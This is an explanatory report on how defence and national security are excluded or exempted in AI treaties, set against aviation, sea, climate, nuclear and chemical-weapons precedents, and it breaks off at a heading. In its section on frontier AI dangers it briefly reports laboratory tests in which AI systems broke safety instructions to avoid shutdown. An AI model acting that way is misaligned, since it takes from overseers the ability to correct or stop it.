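# Military and National Security Exclusions in International AI Negotiations

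## What it means to leave military uses out of a negotiation

Governments have agreed to leave military uses out of most international negotiations on artificial intelligence (AI). The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty does not cover national defence, and each state may exempt its national security activities. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI, but neither may take up military AI, which diplomats discuss elsewhere. These limits are easy to misread because lawyers and officials use the same few words for different arrangements.

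### Mandates and scope clauses

A negotiation normally begins with what diplomats call a negotiating mandate, a decision on what a negotiating body may discuss, what it should produce and by when. The word "mandate" on its own has a broader meaning. IPS's *UN80* (2026), a news report on the UN's review of its own workload, uses it for any decision by which member states guide the organisation's work. In many of these decisions, member states only request a report.

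The UN General Assembly's *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2017), adopted in December 2016, is an example of a full negotiating mandate. In it, the Assembly decided to convene a conference to negotiate a legally binding instrument prohibiting nuclear weapons. It set the place (New York), the dates (a week in March 2017 and about three weeks in June and July) and the rules of procedure, and it required a progress report at its next session. More recently, the Assembly asked a committee on international tax cooperation to submit the final text of a framework convention and two early protocols.

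Usually a parent body grants the mandate, as the Assembly did in both those cases. In the Council of Europe, the parent body is the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments. The ministers instructed a committee to draft a convention on activities within the lifecycle of AI systems, meaning everything from a system's design to its retirement, according to the explanatory report to the AI treaty (Council of Europe, 2024). Elsewhere, the negotiators' own governments have to agree on the mandate among themselves, as they do in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons* refers to a 1995 document recording what all the Conference's members had agreed about their mandate on that subject. In such a body, one unwilling member can stop the talks before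 they start.

"Mandate" can also mean the authority that a party gives its own negotiator. In *Authorisation of the opening of negotiations for a Council of Europe convention* (2022), the European Commission requested authority to negotiate for the EU in the treaty talks, with instructions in an annex. The EU's member governments approved the request that November in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022). Such instructions bind only that party's delegation, so other delegations can still raise anything the mandate of the talks allows.

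A scope clause is the part of a treaty, law or resolution that sets out which activities the text covers. Unlike the mandate, which binds the negotiators while they work, a treaty's scope clause binds the states that join it for as long as it is in force. Negotiators with a broad mandate may still settle on a narrow scope, either because one group insists or because a narrow text will attract more signatures. It is therefore impossible to tell from the finished treaty alone whether the negotiators were unable to deal with military AI or chose not to.

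### Where a military limit enters

The most basic limit on a negotiation is one set by the founding statute of the organisation that hosts it. Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's 1949 statute puts "matters relating to national defence" outside the organisation's scope. Forde (2021) describes how governments soon relied on this exclusion. When Winston Churchill used the organisation's parliamentary assembly in 1950 to call for a European army, the Committee of Ministers replied that decisions on national defence were not the organisation's business. The organisation's AI treaty, written more than seventy years later, repeats the statute's words. Negotiators who wanted the treaty to cover armies would first have had to find a way around the statute.

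A limit can also come from a body's mandate. The UN Charter allows the General Assembly to discuss armies, and the Assembly does so every year. But the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which set up the scientific panel and the dialogue, describes their work as "limited to the non-military domain". The two bodies are to assess and discuss, not draft a treaty, but the limit works the same way. Member states chose it and could lift it with another resolution if enough of them wanted to.

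The Council of Europe's statute mentions defence but not national security, so the negotiators of its AI treaty had to write in the permission to leave out national security activities. States can bargain over such a limit until the text is final. After that, removing it takes an amendment, and states that joined partly because of the limit have little reason to agree to one.

### Excluding, exempting and sending elsewhere

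An exclusion places a subject outside a text, so the text binds no state on it. An exemption lets a state choose not to apply the text to some of its activities, sometimes on conditions. The Council of Europe treaty has both. It excludes defence matters, which "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty. It has an exemption for national security, where a state "is not required to apply" the treaty, according to the explanatory report. The exemption has conditions, including that the activities must still be consistent with the state's other obligations under international law.

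Officials and commentators use "exemption" and "exclusion" interchangeably. The Council of Europe's explanatory report calls the defence clause an "exemption", while the European Commission (2025), explaining the treaty to EU governments, described national security activities as "excluded". Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) refers to a "blanket exemption" for national security. "Exemption" is correct, but "blanket" overlooks the conditions. The operative verb is a safer guide than the label. If a party "shall not be required" to do something, it may still do it, and other parties may press it to. If the matter is excluded, they have no treaty provision to cite.

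Negotiators can also send a subject to another forum, which settles who will discuss it but leaves open what the rules will be. Forde notes that the ministers who turned Churchill down in 1950 also said they hoped governments and "the competent international organisations" would soon deal with the defence of Europe. At the UN, military AI goes to the First Committee, the General Assembly committee for disarmament and international security. Acting on that committee's report, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024).

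Governments often defend excluding military uses from a negotiation by pointing to another forum that discusses them. The strength of that defence depends on what the other forum has authority to do. The mandate in the 2024 resolution, for example, was for the Secretary-General to write a report. Military uses can therefore be left out of one body's agenda and included in another's without anyone having authority to negotiate rules on them.

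### Armed forces, military purposes, weapons

Whoever writes a military limit also has to decide what counts as military. There are three common ways of drawing the line:

- By actor: the rules do not apply to armed forces, whatever they do with AI.
- By purpose: the rules do not apply to military uses of AI, whoever carries them out.
- By object: the rules do not apply to weapons, or to one class of weapons.

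How the exclusion is defined matters most for private companies. Suppose a firm writes targeting software under contract to an army, and the army runs its payroll on an ordinary commercial system. An exclusion based on the actor would exempt the payroll system but not the firm's software, while one based on purpose would do the reverse. An exclusion for weapons would probably exempt neither the payroll system nor much of the software that helps officers choose what to attack, because lawyers can argue that such software is not a weapon.

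All three lines exist in practice. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the EU's Court of Justice drew one by actor in 2020, when it held that the national security exception in EU law covers purely governmental activity but not activity that involves a private company. EU lawmakers drew theirs by purpose. The AI Act of 2024, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, does not apply to systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of who is acting. Vogiatzoglou thinks this arguably conflicts with the court's case law. The UN Secretary-General's report on military AI draws a line by object. It concentrates on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time, according to *Artificial intelligence in the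 military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

### Defence, security and dual-use models

National defence means the activities of armed forces and defence ministries. National security is broader, covering the protection of the state against serious threats, including intelligence work and some policing and border control. In the 2020 ruling that Vogiatzoglou discusses, the EU's Court of Justice tied national security to protecting the state's essential functions and society's basic interests, and counted the fight against terrorism as part of it. A treaty that excludes only defence still covers a domestic intelligence agency that searches phone records with AI, but a treaty that also excludes national security might not.

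The reasons for leaving the two fields out also differ. The AI Act's *Recital 24* excludes military uses on the grounds that public international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. It excludes national security on the grounds that, under the EU's founding treaty, this remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The second argument rejects outside involvement altogether, so a government that holds this view will not be satisfied by the offer of a different forum.

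It is hard to say where national security ends. Vogiatzoglou notes that EU law defines it in very similar terms to "public security", which covers ordinary policing, and that the court separates the two mainly by how serious and how specific a threat is. A company can hardly apply that test in advance, when it puts a product on the market. The line between defence and security is also unclear, since UNODA's examples of military and security applications of AI include counter-piracy, counter-terrorism and border security.

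Dual-use means usable for both civilian and military purposes, and the term fits general-purpose AI models unusually well. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) defines general-purpose AI by its ability to perform, or adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. Hospitals already use such models to cut the time staff spend on paperwork. An army can buy access to the same model from the same company and use it to summarise intelligence reports. The company may adjust the model for each customer, but it doesn't have to build a second one.

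Under Recital 24 of the AI Act, a company that markets a system for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the Act, but the army's use of the system falls outside it. The Council of Europe's treaty similarly covers dual-use systems insofar as their intended purpose is unrelated to national security. Both rules cover some uses of a model and not others. This approach works tolerably well for harms that arise in use, such as a biased decision about a patient. It is harder to apply to the company's earlier work of training the model, testing it for dangerous abilities and guarding it against theft, because the hospital and the army will use the same model.

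### The dangers of frontier AI

That earlier stage matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A model at the frontier one year is ordinary the next, and few organisations can build one. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. Private firms produced 91% of all notable models. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", so these figures if anything understate the concentration. The central warning of the panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in AI's capabilities.

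Cyberattack is one of four dangers that lead people to ask for international agreement on these models. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report of 2026, a separate expert assessment, found that both criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations. The criminal groups are a civilian problem, but the state-sponsored attackers may work for an army or an intelligence service while using the same model and much the same methods.

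Another concern is that a model could help a would-be attacker develop biological or chemical weapons by supplying knowledge they lack. Evidence is difficult to gather. The safety report warns that studying how AI assists weapons development could itself breach national security laws or the treaties banning these weapons, and that much of the relevant data is classified.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, whoever owns it. The UN panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist. It cites laboratory tests in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, though these tests do not show how often this would happen outside the laboratory.

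The last danger is military use itself, from autonomous weapons to systems that advise commanders. The UN panel cannot assess it because its mandate covers only the non-military domain.

In an expert survey covered by Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, and at 21% for cyberattacks, weapons and other mass harm, if companies and organisations stay on their current course. The survey defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. These percentages are not the odds of mass death, because a very costly cyberattack that killed nobody would also count. They are considered guesses, but they are large enough to explain why governments are under pressure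 to negotiate.

A rule on how companies train, test and secure their models might reduce several of these dangers without mentioning military uses. But governments want frontier models for their forces, and a government that accepts limits will want to know whether a rival's military is following them. It is therefore unclear whether states can negotiate over these dangers while excluding military uses.

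## How earlier treaties dealt with military activity, 1944 to 2018

Before they negotiated over AI, governments had to decide how to handle armed forces in treaties on aircraft, ships, reactor fuel and chemicals. They excluded the military from some treaties and wrote rules for it in others, but neither choice reliably produced a good treaty. The Chicago Convention on civil aviation excludes military aircraft and has worked well for eighty years. The Biological Weapons Convention covers armed forces, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from running the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

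### Aircraft

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944, sets common rules for international flights. Under Article 3, it applies "only to civil aircraft" and not to state aircraft, meaning those "used in military, customs and police services".

The negotiators left no official record of why they chose these words, according to the *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994), a legal study by ICAO, the UN agency that runs the convention. The study also describes how earlier attempts to separate civil from military aviation failed. After the First World War, the victors banned Germany from having an air force. Three committees of experts separately concluded that nobody could prevent civil aviation from being converted to military use without holding back civil aviation itself. The Allies' Supreme Council still insisted on rules, and was given a test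 for military aircraft based on engine size, speed and load. Many civil aircraft soon met that test, and governments dropped it.

The Chicago Convention's drafters abandoned the attempt to define a military aircraft by its build. An aircraft's status depends instead on the service it is performing at the time, so an airliner can lose its civil status for a single flight. The chairman of the drafting committee later wrote that the negotiators knew the wording was vague but thought it more practical than a definition. ICAO suggested applying it by weighing eleven factors, including the cargo, the crew, who controls the flight and how secret it is.

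The 1944 Chicago Convention excludes state aircraft, which include aircraft used in military, customs and police services, but governments can disagree about which flights qualify. In 1985 American fighters forced down an EgyptAir flight carrying people whom the United States linked to the hijacking of a cruise ship, the Achille Lauro. The EgyptAir pilot believed the flight was a civil charter, but the United States argued that the secrecy of the mission and the armed soldiers on board made the plane a state aircraft. Israel made a similar argument in 1986 after intercepting a Libyan airliner with Syrian officials on board, but the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization condemned the interception.

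In both disputes, the government that intercepted the aircraft was the one that called it a state aircraft. It had reason to, because the exclusion removes privileges as well as duties. Civil aircraft have rights to cross other members' territory, but state aircraft need the other country's authorisation. A government therefore gains little by labelling its own doubtful flights military.

The Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, but it has come to restrict what armed forces may do to civilian ones. Article 3 requires states to show "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their military and other state aircraft. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, the members adopted an amendment, Article 3 *bis*, against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. It did not have enough ratifications to take effect until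 1998. In 2025 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization found that Russia had breached its obligations under international air law in the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014.

### Warships

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contains both an exclusion and an exemption for navies. Under Article 236, the convention's rules on protecting the marine environment do not apply to warships or to other government ships on non-commercial service. The article rests on the old principle that a warship is immune from enforcement by any foreign state. Each government must still ensure that its ships act consistently with the convention "so far as is reasonable and practicable", without impairing their operations.

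How much that duty achieves depends on the government. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, exempts warships on similar terms, so no other state could have forced the US Navy to follow its limits on dumping plastic. In 1987 the US Congress required the navy to follow them, with extra time to comply.

Article 298 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) lets a state declare that it does not accept the convention's compulsory procedures for "disputes concerning military activities". Those procedures allow one party to take another before an international court or tribunal without asking for its consent each time, and naval powers did not want judges ruling on their operations. A state that makes the declaration is still bound by the convention's rules, but other states cannot use the procedures against it in these disputes. China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom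 have all made this declaration. The United States has not joined the convention. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. has resolved the ambiguity in military activities exemption clause*, a page on the arguments over American membership, reproduces a draft declaration under which each state would have "the exclusive right to determine" whether its own activities were military.

Judges have not accepted that governments alone decide whether an activity is military. In 2016 the tribunal in the Philippines' case against China declined to rule on a standoff between Chinese ships and Philippine marines at a reef, because it considered the situation military. It did rule on China's building of artificial islands, because China had repeatedly described the work as civilian.

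The exemption can also hurt the state that claims it. In October 2012, Ghana detained an Argentine navy training ship over a debt claim. Argentina withdrew its military exemption "with immediate effect" on 26 October, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's list, *Declarations made by States Parties under article 298*. Argentina then brought a case under the convention, and the tribunal ordered the ship's release in December.

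States still disagree over what law governs military activities in the exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast, according to *Military Activities* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book. Some maritime powers think their navies may operate in a foreign zone much as they do on the high seas. The disagreement persists partly because Article 298 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea keeps many of the cases that could settle it away from judges.

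### Military emissions

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, has a reputation for exempting armed forces. The US Department of Defense did seek a blanket exemption for all military operations and training, according to *Climate Treaty* (1997), an internal American memo written shortly before the final talks. No other agency or White House office backed it, and the State Department resisted raising any exemption at Kyoto. The Department of Defense then asked for a narrower exemption, centred on multilateral operations and on fuel for international transport.

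American officials looked for a quiet way to obtain it. The memo records advice to seek a decision by the parties or a statement from the chair, because either would attract less attention than a clause in the protocol. A declassified U.S. State Department report on the talks describes a plan to present the matter as "methodological".

The result was one paragraph in a decision on methods for counting emissions under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC, 1997). States leave emissions from "multilateral operations pursuant to the Charter of the United Nations" out of their national totals and report them separately. Other emissions from operations go into the totals of one or more of the countries involved. The decision also keeps emissions from fuel for international shipping and aviation, whether civilian or military, out of national totals.

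According to *Climate Treaty and National Security* (1998), an internal US paper, the government wanted to make sure that no country would stay out of a peacekeeping or humanitarian operation for fear of exceeding its emissions budget. It also wanted allies to keep supplying fuel abroad. The paper does not describe a blanket exemption, since domestic operations, training and military buildings still counted towards the national total. *National security and climate change* (2022) reprints a passage by Burkely Hermann of the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, who also describes the exemptions as limited, and narrower than either the Pentagon or the treaty's critics would have liked. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

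The larger problem is reporting. Industrialised countries must submit a yearly inventory of their emissions, which has categories for military fuel use. But separate military figures are voluntary, as *Accounting for the Uncounted* (2025), by the British charity Conflict and Environment Observatory, explains. If a government merges its army's fuel emissions with others, the national total may be right, but nobody outside can check the military part. Only six countries earned even a "fair" rating for the accessibility of their military data in 2025.

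Alexander (2025), in *Military spending and emissions are rising but reporting is getting worse*, looked at the three largest military spenders, using inventories for 2023:

| Country | Military spending, 2023 | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $916 billion | No inventory submitted |
| China | $297 billion | No military emissions; latest inventory covers 2021 |
| Russia | $109 billion | 42 million tonnes, mixed with other government emissions; no usable figure for vehicles, ships and aircraft |

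Russia's entry fell from 40 million tonnes in 2020 to 15 million in 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine. Alexander notes that military fuel use is unlikely to have fallen that year. China, which the climate convention treats as a developing country, has looser reporting duties than the other two.

Alexander puts the military share of world emissions at an estimated 5.5%, compared with 3% for shipping. The estimate is uncertain because researchers must estimate what governments don't report. Reporting has not improved since. The UNFCCC's *National Inventory Submissions 2026* (2026) lists no submission from the United States, and CEOBS's *Military emissions* page describes the newest data as less transparent again.

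Some armed forces have set their own emissions targets. A study by Scientists for Global Responsibility found near-term targets in nine of 26 countries, but only four of the nine covered all of the armed forces' core emissions (summarised in Sustainability Online, *Most militaries making ‘little progress’ on reducing emissions, study finds*, 2026).

### Reactor fuel for submarines

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 leaves some military activity outside its rules. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any. They also accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities". A reactor that drives a submarine falls outside both obligations because it is military but not a weapon. Some states without nuclear weapons had wanted to keep the option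 of nuclear-powered ships.

Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, a document known as INFCIRC/153, sets out how a state may use the gap:

1. The state tells the IAEA what it plans to do. It must make clear that it has not promised to keep this particular material in peaceful use, and that it will not use the material for nuclear weapons or other explosives while safeguards are off.
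2. The state and the agency make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. The agency has to agree to the arrangement, and to do so promptly. Its agreement covers timing, procedures and reporting. It has no power to approve the military activity itself and no right to classified knowledge of it.
4. While the material is outside safeguards, the state keeps the agency informed of its total quantity and composition, and of any exports.
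5. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

Under this procedure, the agency knows how much material is outside its view but cannot see where it is. This is a serious weakness when the fuel is highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a bomb, and may stay inside a submarine for decades. Canada planned a nuclear-powered fleet in 1987 but dropped the plan two years later, and the provision went unused for half a century.

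Australia may become the first country to use paragraph 14. In September 2021, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States told the IAEA that they would work on nuclear-powered submarines for the Australian navy under a partnership called AUKUS, according to *Naval nuclear propulsion* (IAEA, 2024). Talks on an arrangement under Article 14, Australia's version of the paragraph, were continuing in June 2026, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna (2026). The talks include how to account for material at the new facilities that the programme needs.

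China objects that the NPT never envisaged countries with nuclear weapons giving weapons-grade uranium to a country without them, and wants all IAEA members to have a say. The UK government's *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2025) says the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion. That is true, but it does not settle whether they foresaw this kind of transfer. In the UK government's *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2025), the three countries promise that inspectors will be able to verify, throughout the submarines' lives, that Australia has diverted no declared material. That would be considerably more than paragraph 14 requires. The IAEA's Director General will send the finished arrangement to the agency's Board for "appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board could refuse it.

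Brazil is developing its own submarine reactor under a different agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency. That agreement provides for "special procedures" for naval propulsion instead of suspending safeguards. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, an Australian statement to the Board, welcomes Brazil's continuing cooperation with both agencies on how to apply these procedures. The Korea Times reported in *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) that South Korea formally asked in September 2026 to begin its own consultations under Article 14. The first completed arrangement will influence what later applicants can ask for, which partly explains why the Australian talks are so contentious.

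### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has no military exclusion. An exclusion would have defeated its purpose, since armies held the weapons. The difficulty was banning the weapons without banning the chemical industry. Many dangerous chemicals have ordinary uses (thiodiglycol is used to make both ink and mustard gas), and chemists can always make new ones that are not on any list.

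The Chemical Weapons Convention uses what lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, which bans things by their intended purpose. Under Article II, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the convention, and then only if the type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore hold chlorine that would be unlawful in an artillery shell. The same test applies whether a company or an army holds the chemical. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical attack, and military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, so an army may keep poisonous rocket fuel.

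Because the convention's rule concerns intentions, enforcing it takes evidence, and the convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to gather it. States had to declare their stockpiles and destroy them under inspection, mostly at military sites. Any party can also request a "challenge inspection" of any place on another party's territory. A procedure called managed access allows armed forces to accept inspectors without giving up all their secrets. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment or limit inspectors to rooms that the inspectors pick at random, but it must then find other ways to show that it is complying.

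In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons stockpiles, which had totalled more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined the convention in 2013, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had gone on to use sarin and chlorine. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, partly because accusing another state strains diplomatic relations. Still, the investigators gave other governments an official finding against Syria, when they might otherwise have had only rival intelligence claims.

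The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has the same kind of criterion. It bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, whoever holds them. The convention has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. Western governments doubted that inspection could work and that germ weapons were much use in war, and they accepted a treaty without inspections. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes.

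The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and no international body had the power to inspect the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. States then spent years drafting an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001 on the grounds that it would expose biodefence work and trade secrets without catching violators. In 2022 the parties set up a working group whose tasks include reconsidering verification.

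### Personal data

Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 treaty on personal data, began with a broad exemption and later moved towards a conditional one. It originally let a state declare that it would not apply the treaty to "certain categories of automated personal data files". The state had to list the categories but did not have to justify them. This made joining easier and let governments exclude their most sensitive files. Russia, for example, excluded personal data covered by its laws on state secrets.

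The modernised version, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2018, ends that freedom. States must apply it to both the public and the private sector, so a government cannot exempt an entire intelligence service. They may make exceptions for national security and defence, but only from listed provisions, such as the duty to tell people what is happening to their data. Each exception must have a basis in law and be "a necessary and proportionate measure in a democratic society". Governments may also limit the powers of their ordinary data protection authority over security and defence work, provided that another independent body supervises that work effectively.

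The drafters included defence although the Council of Europe's Statute excludes it. Governments have been slow to ratify the new version, which by 2025 still had fewer than the 38 ratifications it needs to enter into force, so there is little evidence of how well the conditions work.

### When leaving the military out does damage

A military exclusion does least harm when a treaty can achieve its aim without the armed forces. Airline passengers are safe as long as air forces keep clear of them, and air forces have their own reasons to avoid collisions. Military emissions cannot be kept separate in this way, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whether it comes from a tank or a lorry. But the harm from excluding them is roughly proportional to the military's share of emissions. If armed forces produce 5.5% of emissions, a treaty that ignored them could still deal with the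 other 94.5%.

The share of nuclear material exempt from inspection is a poor guide to the risk. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and a submarine reactor can hold many times that. One uninspected core could pose a greater weapons risk than all the power-station fuel under inspection, so the naval reactor provision needs conditions that the aviation treaty does not.

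What a government gives up by calling something military also matters. An aircraft that counts as military loses its right to cross borders, and Argentina, having excluded naval disputes from the courts, found that it could not bring its own. A government that hides its army's fuel use under another heading gives up nothing, so the gap in the emissions data persists. The terms of an exclusion can partly make up for the lack of such a loss. If a state must report how much it has taken outside the rules, as paragraph 14 requires for reactor fuel, others can judge whether the amount is growing.

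A treaty that covers military activity can still fail to expose violations. The Soviet Union ran much of its germ-weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The Biological Weapons Convention covered both military and civilian work but had no inspections. A treaty that left out armies but sent inspectors into civilian laboratories might have had a better chance of exposing the programme.

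## Defence and national security in the Council of Europe treaty and the EU AI Act, 2019 to 2024

The Council of Europe started work on an AI treaty in 2019. The Council's founding statute already excluded national defence from its remit, but it was unclear whether the treaty could cover intelligence services. Governments disputed the treaty's scope until the last stage of the talks, in March 2024, when they agreed on an exemption for national security. The European Union was writing its AI Act during the same years, and the European Commission wanted the treaty to match the Act.

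### What the mandate left open

The Council of Europe's 1949 statute does not define the "matters relating to national defence" that Article 1(d) excludes. Karolína Babická and Cristina Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, writing in Opinio Juris, take them to include military spending, weaponry, alliances and the conduct of operations. They add that other articles of the statute give the organisation authority over human rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law, and that human rights law also applies to defence activities. The organisation's European Convention on Human Rights lets governments suspend some rights in wartime, which would make no sense if the convention did not apply to war. On this reading, Article 1(d) excludes defence policy from the organisation's remit but does not exempt armies from human rights law.

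In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers gave an expert committee, CAHAI, until the end of 2021 to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), do not mention defence or national security. But the minutes of an October 2020 meeting, the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020), include a reminder that the feasibility study covered "only the non-military use of AI", and record no argument about this limit.

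The experts adopted their final paper in December 2021, and it went to the ministers as the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). They concluded from Article 1(d) that no Council of Europe instrument, binding or not, could cover national defence. They reached no conclusion on dual-use systems or national security and recommended further thought, "taking into account possible difficulties". Campaigners already disliked this. *The Council of Europe’s recommendation for a legal framework on AI* reports that Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law told Politico it was "particularly worrisome" that governments could decide whether to include dual-use AI.

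A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over in January 2022 to negotiate the treaty itself. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), required a legal framework that could include a binding instrument "of a transversal character", meaning one applying across all sectors. On their face, these terms contained no limit on defence or national security, and neither did the renewed version, the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023). The experts had also left national security open. Both versions, however, required the committee to follow earlier decisions of the Committee of Ministers.

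The ministers did not need to write a defence limit into the committee's mandate because they set up the committee under the Council of Europe's statute, which excludes national defence, and a committee cannot have wider powers than the organisation that creates it.

### Five drafts

In June 2022 the committee's chair wrote a first draft, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022). Four more versions followed before the text was final, and they treated military and security activities in different ways.

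| Draft | National defence | National security | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Excluded | A ground for limiting some procedural rights, if necessary and proportionate | Covered |
| January 2023 | Excluded | Not named; same procedural rights open to limits for "a legitimate public interest" | Design and development covered |
| July 2023 | No exclusion | Exceptions only where existing law already allows them; the same for defence | Excluded, unless testing or other use could interfere with rights |
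| December 2023 | Excluded | Four competing options | Three competing options |
| March 2024 | Excluded | Exemption | Excluded for systems not yet available for use, with a condition |

The January 2023 text, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023), would have covered intelligence services. It gave people the right to have a human review AI decisions that affected their rights, and to know when they were dealing with a machine. A government could limit those rights by law, but only where this was necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, so an intelligence service would have had to justify each limit.

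In July 2023 the chair went further and dropped the defence exclusion from the scope article in the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023). The draft let states make exceptions to the treaty's principles for defence and national security alike, if their domestic law and international obligations already permitted those exceptions. The chair marked both passages as proposals that the committee had not yet discussed, so they do not show what governments had accepted.

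The defence exclusion was back by December, in a draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published after the second reading. On national security it set out four alternatives:

- **Option A:** A party need not apply the treaty to AI that protects "essential national security interests", including through foreign intelligence work, if the activities respect international law and democratic institutions.
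- **Option A2:** Much the same, but without the reference to democratic institutions.
- **Option B:** The treaty does not limit a party's ability to take the measures "that it determines are necessary" for its national security, consistent with its obligations under international law.
- **Option C:** A party may restrict the application of provisions of the treaty where an activity is necessary to protect essential national security interests and respects international law.

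Option B would have let each government decide what its security required. Option C would have let other parties argue about whether a restriction was necessary. Options A and A2 excluded the whole activity from the treaty, so the question of necessity did not arise under it.

The final text follows Option A, with changes that mostly favour governments. The negotiators dropped the word "essential", so the exemption applies to any national security interest. It covers activities "related to the protection of" those interests, which is a broader category than activities that protect them. The negotiators also replaced "if" with "with the understanding that". Under the earlier wording, an intelligence service that broke human rights law would arguably have lost the exemption and become subject to the treaty's duties. Under the final wording, the service is expected to obey the law, but the text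 does not specify what happens if it doesn't.

### Who wanted what

The December draft does not name the governments behind each option, and the governments bargained in private. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician, followed the talks for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments. Ævarsdóttir (2024) recounts in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* that she could attend the committee's plenary meetings but not its drafting group, which admitted only potential parties to the treaty. The drafting group made some of the final compromises on scope at the very end, leaving the plenary no time for meaningful debate.

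The European Commission's position is the clearest. Babická and Giacomin report that it pressed for wording that would explicitly exclude AI built only for military or security use, in line with the AI Act. The Commission had a practical reason to want this exclusion, because it was negotiating for the EU, whose founding treaty leaves national security to the member states. A broader AI treaty would have created duties that the EU could not carry out through the AI Act.

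Much less is known about what the United States wanted on national security. According to media reports that Babická and Giacomin cite, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to leave private companies out of the treaty, which is a separate question. Ævarsdóttir quotes a letter from campaigners to Antony Blinken, then the US Secretary of State. They wrote that if his department feared a conflict with American law, it should seek an exception for itself and not "ask every other nation at the table to sacrifice safeguards". The letter shows what the campaigners suspected, but not that Washington proposed any of the four options.

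Observer states such as the United States and Japan had no vote in the committee, but they had influence because a treaty meant to set a worldwide standard needed some countries outside Europe to sign. The experts had recommended in 2021 that such countries should be able to join, and the United States signed on the day the treaty opened for signature.

### National defence: Article 3(4)

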